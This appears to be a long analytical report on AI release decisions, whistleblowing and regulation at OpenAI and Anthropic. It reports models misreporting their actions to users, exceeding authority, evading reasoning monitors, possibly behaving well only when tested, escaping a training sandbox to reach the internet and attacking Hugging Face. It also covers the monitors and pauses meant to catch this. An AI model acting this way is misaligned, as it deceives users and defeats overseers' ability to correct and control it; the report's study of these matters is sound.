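The concern about monitoring Astra's reasoning came from research that OpenAI itself published. *GPT-6 Astra*, an eWeek article on why the model was controversial (Gonzales, 2026), traced the concern to OpenAI's disclosures and quoted no individual critic. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a different problem, which concerned the model's actions. Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

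Despite the worry, OpenAI had evidence that Astra behaved well. In one set of tests, staff planted tempting targets around a very hard task to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But researchers rely partly on a model's reasoning to learn why it behaved well. If a model can control that text, it could behave well because it has recognised a test, and researchers would be less likely to find out. OpenAI's main reply is that Astra evaded the monitors mostly when researchers told it to.

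The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place while it is still developing a model rated Critical for hacking ability, whatever its plans for release. This is why the company slowed work on Astra itself. The framework's thresholds cover dangerous capabilities, so a decline in how well staff could monitor the model had no fixed consequence.

Neither *Path to Astra* nor the *Safety overview* mentions what the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommended or who gave the final approval. In the first of the two documents, published on 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date and did not mention the decline in monitoring. It disclosed the decline in the second, on release day, when it was too late for outsiders to argue for a delay.

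OpenAI released the model with new restrictions. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, and added monitors that can stop a task if the model seems to exceed its authority. In tests that used tricks to get help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but repeated attempts could still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also has to detect people who keep trying.

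### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model wrote better than the previous version and needed less help with long tasks, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which drew on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. But in internal tests, it misled users about its actions more often than the previous version did. It also started tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools where that could be unsafe.

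In an Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers, but names none of them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement to CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and describing its work to users. Jain described a trade-off with "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, and that persistence may have made it more willing to exceed its authority.

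None of the reported problems involved a dangerous capability covered by the *Preparedness Framework*. They fit better with OpenAI's promise, made after the GPT-4o update, to let deception and unreliability block a launch. That promise may have helped the researchers by giving them the kind of rule that the GPT-4o testers had lacked. However, Jain referred only to a "bar", and after the summer's incidents executives had other reasons to be wary of a model that ignores limits.

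Jain explained the decision to the public, but the news reports don't say who made it. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, wrote that the company had shelved its plans, while Beaumont called the decision a delay. Both are partly right, since InfoCity reported that OpenAI gave up on releasing that version but planned to study what had caused the problems and to train its base further for later GPT-6 models. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November.

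### A second training pause and the November account

On 20 September, eight days before OpenAI announced its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a different research model got onto the internet during training and reached a public chatbot. It was supposed to be working offline. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the training run stopped, according to Mint. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. InfoCity reported that this pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra, so the decision about that model was separate.

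In its November account of how it manages frontier risk, OpenAI says that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models test the barriers by trying to break out. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that work now pauses automatically if a research model reaches the internet. Once someone orders a halt, the system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. The automatic pause is probably the more important change, because the delay in September came after the alarm, and a faster shutdown doesn't help while people are still deciding whether to order one.

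According to the November account, staff review the alerts a model set off during internal use before the company releases it publicly, so its behaviour inside the company serves as evidence in the release decision. Employees can also propose that the company disclose a safety incident, and SAG handles disagreements about these proposals. This gives staff a say in what the public learns, though company leaders still settle the disputes.

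On 30 November, OpenAI said the September pause had hurt it competitively and gave this as a reason for standards that all developers would share, Anews reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The same problem arises in the earlier two-company game, where a company that delays alone falls behind. OpenAI has an interest in making this argument, because shared standards would also slow its rivals.

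### Anthropic's delay before training

On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pre-training is the first and most general stage of training and produces the base that later stages refine.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against the theft of its model weights. The company had reason to think its security needed work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei considered typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry.

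The news reports name no employee who asked for the delay and don't say whom Amodei consulted. The evaluation group METR had recently looked at internal data and interviewed staff, but its published finding was an estimate that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

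Anthropic had withdrawn its general commitment to pause in February, so no written rule required the delay. The company presented its measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei announced the decision, but it is unclear from the reports what part the board or the Responsible Scaling Officer played.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. If Amodei isn't satisfied with progress by January, the delay will continue. After OpenAI's August pause, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner had argued that the point of slowing down is to have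 enough time to meet a reasonable standard, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Amodei's offer to extend the delay fits that view, but only Anthropic will judge whether it has met the standard.

This was a decision about training, but it also affects release. Starting training later will probably delay the release. Many products can also be built on one base model, as with OpenAI's plan to reuse the base of GPT-6.1 Astra, so a weakness introduced at this stage may reach all of them. And Anthropic can change course more cheaply before it has paid for the training and promised the result to customers.

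A late start doesn't guarantee a careful release, though. If Anthropic kept to its original launch date, it would have to make up the six weeks, possibly by cutting the tests at the end. The time it allows for testing in 2027 will be better evidence of its caution than the January start date.

Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks equals nearly half of a three-month lead, about 23% of a six-month lead, and about 12% of a twelve-month lead.

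Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, argues that outsiders cannot check any of this, because they never saw the original November date and will not see the training start. It also points out that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November. The post says the pause in general releases that Scripps News reported covers some newer models until filters against misuse improve. The company's current products arrived on time.

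The post's author still believes, with good reason, that Anthropic delayed something. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share offering, filed on 26 October, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It listed the delay among the risks to investors.

### What moved each decision

| Decision | Warning beforehand | Written rule | Most likely influence | Other explanations |
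|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update: released, then withdrawn | Testers' vague unease | None that made sycophancy block a launch | Good results with users | Testers had not identified the danger |
| GPT-6 Astra: delayed, then released | Test results on hacking ability | Critical threshold requires safeguards | Safety framework | July incident, government attention |
| GPT-6.1 Astra: held back | Researchers' findings on honesty and limits | 2025 promise to let bad behaviour block a launch | Concerns raised by staff | Recent incidents, politics, a flawed product |
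| Anthropic's next model: training delayed | No specific incident | None that required a delay | The chief executive's choice | Share offering, overdue security work, politics |

The July incident is the most serious rival explanation for what OpenAI did. It directly caused the two-week training pause, and it may have made executives more willing to listen to what followed. But it came before both release decisions, so it cannot explain why OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. The test results do fit these decisions. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra respected limits better than its predecessor, and that GPT-6.1 Astra respected them less well. This makes it more likely that the researchers' findings mattered.

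Other events during those 25 days complicate the comparison. Amodei and Altman called for an industry slowdown, and a research model got onto the internet. OpenAI announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and the same day it argued that developers should need safety documentation to continue frontier training. A company that expects questions about its safety record has a reason to announce a delay. There was also a commercial reason, because customers don't want a model that misreports what it has done.

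Political pressure on AI companies was mixed. Trump had dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and described fears about AI as a "hoax", according to CBS News. California pushed for more caution, but it sued OpenAI in November, too late to have influenced the September decisions. The suit alleges that OpenAI's internal culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, ITPro reported. OpenAI published its account of managing frontier risk in the same week, and some of it may be a defence.

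Share offerings could also encourage a company either to delay a product or to release it. In August both companies were preparing for expected offerings. A serious accident just before one could be ruinous, but a delayed product could put investors off. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its offering and began trading on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's announcement. Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that commentators had already read Amodei's September essay on slowing down as marketing for the offering, but Alberto preferred to take it at face value.

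Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the November announcement. Tech Trenches noted that index funds had to buy the shares that day because a major index was adding them. Nobody can therefore tell how much of the rise came from the essay. If investors did welcome the delay, it may have cost the company less than Amodei suggested, which would make it weaker evidence of commitment.

Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay, but an incident may still have changed his mind. In August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. In September, Amodei gave two reasons why his position had hardened, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. One company's accident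 may have made its main rival more careful, just as airlines are supposed to learn from each other's accidents. The commentator thezvi is less generous, arguing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing because circumstances force it to, in ways that aren't obvious from outside.

Staff also have influence because they can leave. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the company would have lost even more researchers without its August pause. If he is right, executives were responding to the risk of losing staff as well as to the danger itself. That influence would fade if the company needed those researchers less.

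Each approach therefore has one case that supports it, but no case rules out the alternatives. The evidence is strongest for the safety framework in the GPT-6 Astra case, because OpenAI had written down in advance what a Critical rating would require and then did roughly that. The evidence is weakest for the example set by leaders. Amodei gave something up where staff could see it, as leaders should under the social learning account, but nobody has yet published evidence that Anthropic employees raise more concerns as a result.

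### Why delays are easier to see than overruled warnings

Three of these four cases are delays, but this is weak evidence of how often AI companies delay releases, because a company has no reason to announce that someone objected to a release and was overruled. The GPT-4o case is public because the model misbehaved in front of a very large number of people. If users had noticed nothing, OpenAI would have had no failure to explain, even if its testers had been just as uneasy.

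An invented example shows how much this can mislead readers. Suppose staff raise serious concerns about 20 releases, and the company delays 5 and goes ahead with 15. It announces 4 of the delays, but only 1 of the overruled concerns becomes public. A reader who knows of only these 5 cases might conclude that the company listens 80% of the time, when the true figure is 25%.

Some delays also stay hidden for a while. In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly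 late. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) reported the delay in June, citing Bloomberg.

That small episode is a clearer example of how a warning should work than any of the four larger cases. The account names the roles of the staff involved and the specific danger, the decision-maker heard about it directly, and the company accepted a delay without a public scandal forcing it to act. The danger turned out to be smaller than feared, but the delay may still have been right on the evidence available at the time. The delay lasted only a few days, so we can't tell from it what Amodei would have done if the tests had needed three months.

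Anthropic's larger delay also got less attention than the six-week one in November. The company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei wrote in October that it had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so, according to Tech Trenches. That delay got a social media post some months later, while the November one came with a long essay and international news coverage. The publicity a delay receives is therefore a poor guide to what the company gave up.

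## Cases of staff who objected openly

The safety staff who warned Amodei about Claude 3.7 Sonnet got extra days of testing without going outside the company. Other employees, who did not trust internal channels, have resigned, gone to journalists or criticised their employer in public. Until 2024, former OpenAI employees could lose millions of dollars for criticising the company.

### What it cost to criticise OpenAI

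AI companies pay staff partly in equity, which vests once an employee has worked long enough to earn it. People normally keep vested equity when they leave, but those leaving OpenAI risked losing theirs if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids former employees to criticise the company. The agreement was part of OpenAI's standard exit papers. The New York Times described the arrangement in a June 2024 report, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran as *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance*. AIWI, citing a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the number of former employees under a lifelong ban on criticising the company at more than 500.

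Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress. In 2023 he told Sam Altman that the company should "pivot to safety", and by his account Altman claimed to agree but little changed. He resigned in April 2024 and risked losing his equity by refusing to sign the company's exit agreement. AIWI values that equity at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, and losing it would have left the family with around $350,000. Kokotajlo told the New York Times it was worth $1.7 million.

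One of his complaints concerned a joint OpenAI and Microsoft safety board that was supposed to review new models before their public release. Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI staff believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. When the board found out, he said, it did nothing to stop a wider rollout. A Microsoft spokesman disputed this at the time. If Kokotajlo had signed, he could not have made the allegation without risking his equity.

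OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but a threat can silence people even if the company never carries it out. For someone with $2 million in vested equity, a 10% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $200,000. In the earlier model of one person's choice to object, the agreement meant that people who no longer had a job to lose could still lose a lot through retaliation.

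After the news site Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI promised to drop the clause from its standard papers and to release former employees from it. Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known about the agreements. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* noted in June that the clause might still bind some people. AIWI counts only five people whose release is publicly confirmed, although most would have no reason to announce it.

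### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to those companies. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name.

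The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal activity, but many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. Confidentiality agreements let them raise these dangers only with the companies that might be ignoring them. They made four requests.

| Request | Progress | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on risk-related criticism, and no threat to vested equity | OpenAI dropped the clause and promised to release former staff | Confirmation that all former staff are free to speak |
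| A verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI and Anthropic accept anonymous reports, some of which reach their boards | Reports go to the company, not to an independent body |
| Freedom to raise risks publicly without revealing trade secrets | Staff at several companies now do so under their own names | OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 left the limits unclear |
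| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | None at OpenAI | OpenAI treats leaks to the media as misconduct unless the law protects them |

Companies have made the most progress on the request that was easiest for them to meet. It asked them to drop a clause that had become an embarrassment, and doing so did not give anyone new information about a model. The last request would limit a company's control over its secrets, so the signatories tried to make it acceptable by attaching conditions. Staff would avoid publishing confidential information unnecessarily, and would try an anonymous process first once an adequate one existed.

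In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter in response to its campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. He did not name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

### Twenty-two people or groups who spoke out

AIWI reviewed more than 70 whistleblowing cases related to AI safety and published 22 of them. Six involve named people, and sixteen involve insiders who spoke anonymously to journalists. AIWI relied on public sources such as news reports and congressional records. It invited the individuals to comment but did not contact the companies.

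| Person and company | Concern | What followed, according to AIWI |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Agreements that silenced former staff | Public scrutiny and influence on proposed laws |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Harm that the company knew about and concealed | Online safety laws in the EU and the UK |
| Jack Poulson, Google | A censored search engine for China | Google ended the project |
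| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Vehicle safety | A recall of 2 million vehicles and federal investigations |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | An image generator that made violent and sexualised pictures | Microsoft updated some safety features |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Executives blocked her research on AI risks | Google reorganised its AI ethics work |

All six tried internal channels first. Poulson spent about a month asking Google to explain its search project before he resigned. Gebru had her manager's approval to publish before executives intervened.

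AIWI reports some change at the company in every named case, but only Poulson's ended with a company abandoning a product before launch. Jones's case is closer to a decision about an AI model, but Microsoft kept that product on the market. It is also hard to tell how much each person contributed. AIWI credits Kokotajlo's case with influencing several pieces of legislation but later acknowledges that nobody knows the direct link.

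After Krupski reported his concerns, Tesla put him under surveillance and penalised him. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but AIWI lists him as still unemployed. Google forced Gebru out. Three of the six objectors later founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company where they objected.

The anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026. Six concern OpenAI and five xAI. One of the OpenAI cases adds detail to the complaint that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. Insiders said staff had once found dangerous capabilities only two months into a six-month test, and a test of a few days might have missed them. They also said the company had tested earlier versions of its models than the ones it released.

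All six of AIWI's cases succeeded, but they can't show how often open objection works, because the collection is based on public sources and journalists seldom write about objections that led nowhere. If 200 employees had objected openly and only these six had changed anything, the success rate would be 3%, and AIWI's table would look the same. The personal consequences are equally hard to generalise, because the collection would miss employees who won a concession privately and those whose careers stalled without publicity.

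### The letter that chief executives could sign

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, more than 1,000 AI company employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the number of signatories had passed 1,200 by the next day.

The letter's signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi stressed that they were asking to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. The wording let people sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether it was time to act.

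It also let executives sign. Amodei did, along with several of Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Zvi quotes a count that compares signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These percentages probably understate support among researchers, since the staff totals include people in sales and other jobs, and the organisers seem to have focused on senior people. But an Anthropic engineer took little risk by signing a letter that the chief executive had signed, so a signature is weak evidence that someone would defy their employer.

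The letter may have shown employees how many others shared their worry. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at another AI company, wrote that the letter helped establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter within a day, while Meta declined to comment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, so by his account the letter did not cause the pause.

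### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly on 8 September. He had worked on pre-training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), the researcher argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the danger but carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems.

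Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and stayed in his job. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, an Anthropic employee said Coxon had taken "the group chat public", and six people said staff at several companies then pressed executives to pause development.

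Two days after Coxon's announcement, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin launched the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to help employees work together to hold a company to its safety commitments. Mishkin asked people thinking of leaving to also consider how they could use their leverage by staying.

The executives replied within days. Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower progress, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. The timing suggests that Coxon's resignation affected when they spoke, but Amodei may have started the essay earlier, and he gave other reasons for changing his position.

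### From statements to decisions

A chief executive's call for a slowdown does not in itself delay a release. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched new models that September. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of the month, but it cited the model's behavior in tests, not the public protests.

Staff pressure had clearer effects on other decisions. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that researchers had criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Employees said they had helped make the company friendlier to regulation, while an OpenAI spokesperson said the company took these positions mainly because of what it was seeing in its own technology. Curi's sources said executives were also responding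 to a political backlash against AI.

Altman promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators more access, and OpenAI signed agreements with four of them in November. The access could affect later releases, because an evaluator inside the company may notice a weak test before launch. But OpenAI has not said that it changed any release date as a result.

Open letters are also poorly suited to stopping a particular release. The July signatories named no model, so executives could endorse their whole request and still launch the next product on schedule. An objector who wants to stop a specific model has to explain what is wrong with it, and the most persuasive evidence is usually confidential.

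### Safety warnings and company secrets

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. A leaked description of how a model escaped its test environment could help an attacker, and leaked details of a training method could help a rival catch up, which would make the race worse. An employee who publishes either may increase the danger they want to reduce.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers on 1 October shows how hard it can be to tell a leak from a warning. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety and on getting models to follow human intentions. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that the company had told him verbally that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and had put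 nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its models think.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, gives the other two accounts. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the researchers wrote in their letter to OpenAI that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She wrote that she had needed the access for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

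OpenAI replied that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it agreed with the letter about keeping models monitorable. It gave no further details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

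Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, and both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a sound concern, and a company can enforce the rule more strictly against someone it finds troublesome. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin thought the reasons given looked like a pretext because they were weak and differed for each person, even though all three were dismissed at 2 p.m. But he conceded that OpenAI's motive was unclear.

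OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024 with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had written a memo about its security. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* reports that the main official reason for firing him was that he had leaked information in a document he shared with outside researchers. He said the company told him it would have warned him instead of firing him if he had not written the security memo.

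The October dismissals may deter people even if OpenAI was right. The social learning account predicts that staff will study what happened to these colleagues, but they cannot tell which conduct led to the dismissals. An evaluator may decide it is safest to tell METR as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this effect without publishing personal details by giving staff examples of what they may and may not share with an outside assessor.

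Searches for leakers add to the risk. In February 2026 The Information reported, citing one person, that OpenAI's security team used a special version of ChatGPT to find the sources of news stories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, staff give the system a published article, and it searches internal documents, Slack messages and email for the same information, then lists who had access. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The Decoder quotes no reply from OpenAI. The company's closest public defence is its general argument in October that it cannot work without a high degree of trust.

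Each leak makes this kind of search more powerful. Suppose 200 of OpenAI's roughly 10,500 employees had access to one leaked document and 200 had access to another. If the two groups were otherwise unrelated, only about four innocent people would be in both, along with the leaker. In practice, colleagues have access to many of the same files, so more innocent people would come under suspicion. Access records also don't show whether a leak exposed a trade secret or a shortened safety test.

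The Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* warns that an employee who complains internally, gets nowhere and then leaks anonymously is easy to identify, because the company already knows who complained. All six of AIWI's named people complained internally first. Complaining internally first is fair to the company, but it makes later anonymity much harder, so staff have reason to get legal advice before they complain. The Right to Warn signatories accepted a similar order only if staff could make the first complaint anonymously, and to regulators and an independent body as well as the board.

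### Whether to leave or stay

Coxon got far more attention by resigning than he would have by sending another internal message. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for regulation, told the New York Times that fear of seeming extreme had kept people quiet and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". Members of Congress from both parties called for investigations. Coxon accepted that his resignation alone would not slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

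The drawback of leaving is that a cautious person no longer takes part in the next decision. In the earlier example, five reviewers each have a 20% chance of raising a flaw, so the chance that at least one raises it is 67%. That chance falls to 59% if one reviewer leaves and 49% if two do, assuming nobody equally willing to speak replaces them. The drop is larger if the people who leave were the most outspoken. Coxon worked on training rather than on release reviews, so his absence may matter less to those reviews than an evaluator's would.

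An employee who stays can still threaten to resign. Astral Codex Ten points out that an employee who plans to quit anyway can first offer to stay if the company makes a specific change. Executives have a reason to negotiate only while the employee might still leave. But the employee can postpone the decision forever, since there will always be another release to influence. Deciding in advance what would make them leave, and telling a colleague, would make that harder.

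Employees who stay can also act together. The blog post argues for union-like organisations, which could have as few as two members, and suggests that groups at rival companies could coordinate. If researchers at OpenAI refused to build a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor, and Altman replied that Anthropic would build it first, they could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to refuse too. That would address the problem in the earlier two-company game. Two people told the New York Times that the companies themselves fear that agreeing on a pause could break competition law.

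Under this proposal, companies without such a group could still build the model. The post also concedes that its own example may be on the edge of legality. Researchers may lose their leverage as AI takes over more of their work, which could begin next year, according to the post.

### What gave objectors influence

Scarce skills helped objectors most. Curi reported that a few researchers had pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told her that chief executives had to prioritise safety to keep such people. Wiblin also thinks that companies respond to objections partly because they fear losing staff. This influence varies among staff. In one of AIWI's anonymous cases, more than 30 current and former xAI annotation workers reported that the company's chatbot had produced child sexual abuse material. These workers were presumably much easier to replace than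 the highly paid researchers. And expertise in safety did not protect the three researchers OpenAI fired.

Large numbers of employees can overturn even a board's decision. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candour, staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within days. Staff were not trying to delay a model, but the episode suggests that a credible threat from enough employees could stop a release. It also suggests that employees may use the same threat against the people whose job is to restrain the company. More people will usually sign a milder demand. Thirteen signed the Right to Warn letter, which made four specific requests, while more than 1,200 signed a letter that their own chief executives could support.

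Public attention worked quickly when the complaint was simple and the company could easily fix the problem. Kokotajlo said his private appeal to Altman achieved little, but OpenAI promised to drop its non-disparagement clause soon after Vox exposed it. Readers did not need to understand AI to see what was wrong with reclaiming pay that people had earned. A doubtful test of a model's biological knowledge would be harder to explain and would probably put less pressure on the company.

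Whether staff could afford to object depended mainly on their savings and access to legal help. Kokotajlo could consider giving up $2 million partly because his family would still have had something left. The Right to Warn group had free advice from the law professor Lawrence Lessig, and three of the six people AIWI names are known to have had legal support. Groups such as Psst, a nonprofit that advises technology workers, now offer legal help to people who are still deciding whether to speak. Lawyers cannot make an executive delay a release, but they can tell these people what they have signed and which disclosures the law protects.

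## What the law requires and what enforcement has shown

Lawyers who advise AI staff have more law to work with than in 2024. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, European regulators gained enforcement powers that August, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. None of these laws requires a company to get government permission to release a model. They affect release decisions mainly by making some of a company's own promises legally binding and by protecting some of the employees who object.

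### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that September. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, explain who has to do what. The law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. "Large" developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must:

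- publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and follow it;
- send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, normally every three months;
- give staff who manage risk a way to report dangers anonymously, with monthly updates on the company's response.

All covered developers, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

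A large developer that breaks its own framework or fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For example, a company might promise in its framework not to release a model that can help build biological weapons unless certain filters are in place. Since 2026, releasing the model without those filters would break the law as well as the promise. But the company writes the framework and can rewrite it. If the framework lets the chief executive overrule the company's safety group, as OpenAI's does, overruling the group is legal.

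SB 53 uses computing power to decide which developers it covers, so it may miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He argued that rules aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

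### When a danger breaks no law

California already had a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state report, Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain that the law bans retaliation against employees who report a violation of any law or regulation, whether to a government agency or inside the company. Employees who turn out to be wrong are still protected if they had reasonable cause to believe there was a violation.

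Suppose a product engineer discovers, shortly before a release, that the new model can break into hospital networks and shut down ventilators without human help. The company ran every test its framework promised and published the results honestly, but the model stayed below the threshold because none of the tests involved hospital equipment. The engineer warns the state's attorney general. Hundreds of patients could be in danger, but the engineer has no violation to report, so section 1102.5 may not stop the company from firing the engineer.

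SB 53 closes part of this gap by protecting employees responsible for assessing or managing risk if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. It would therefore protect an evaluator who gave the same warning as the engineer.

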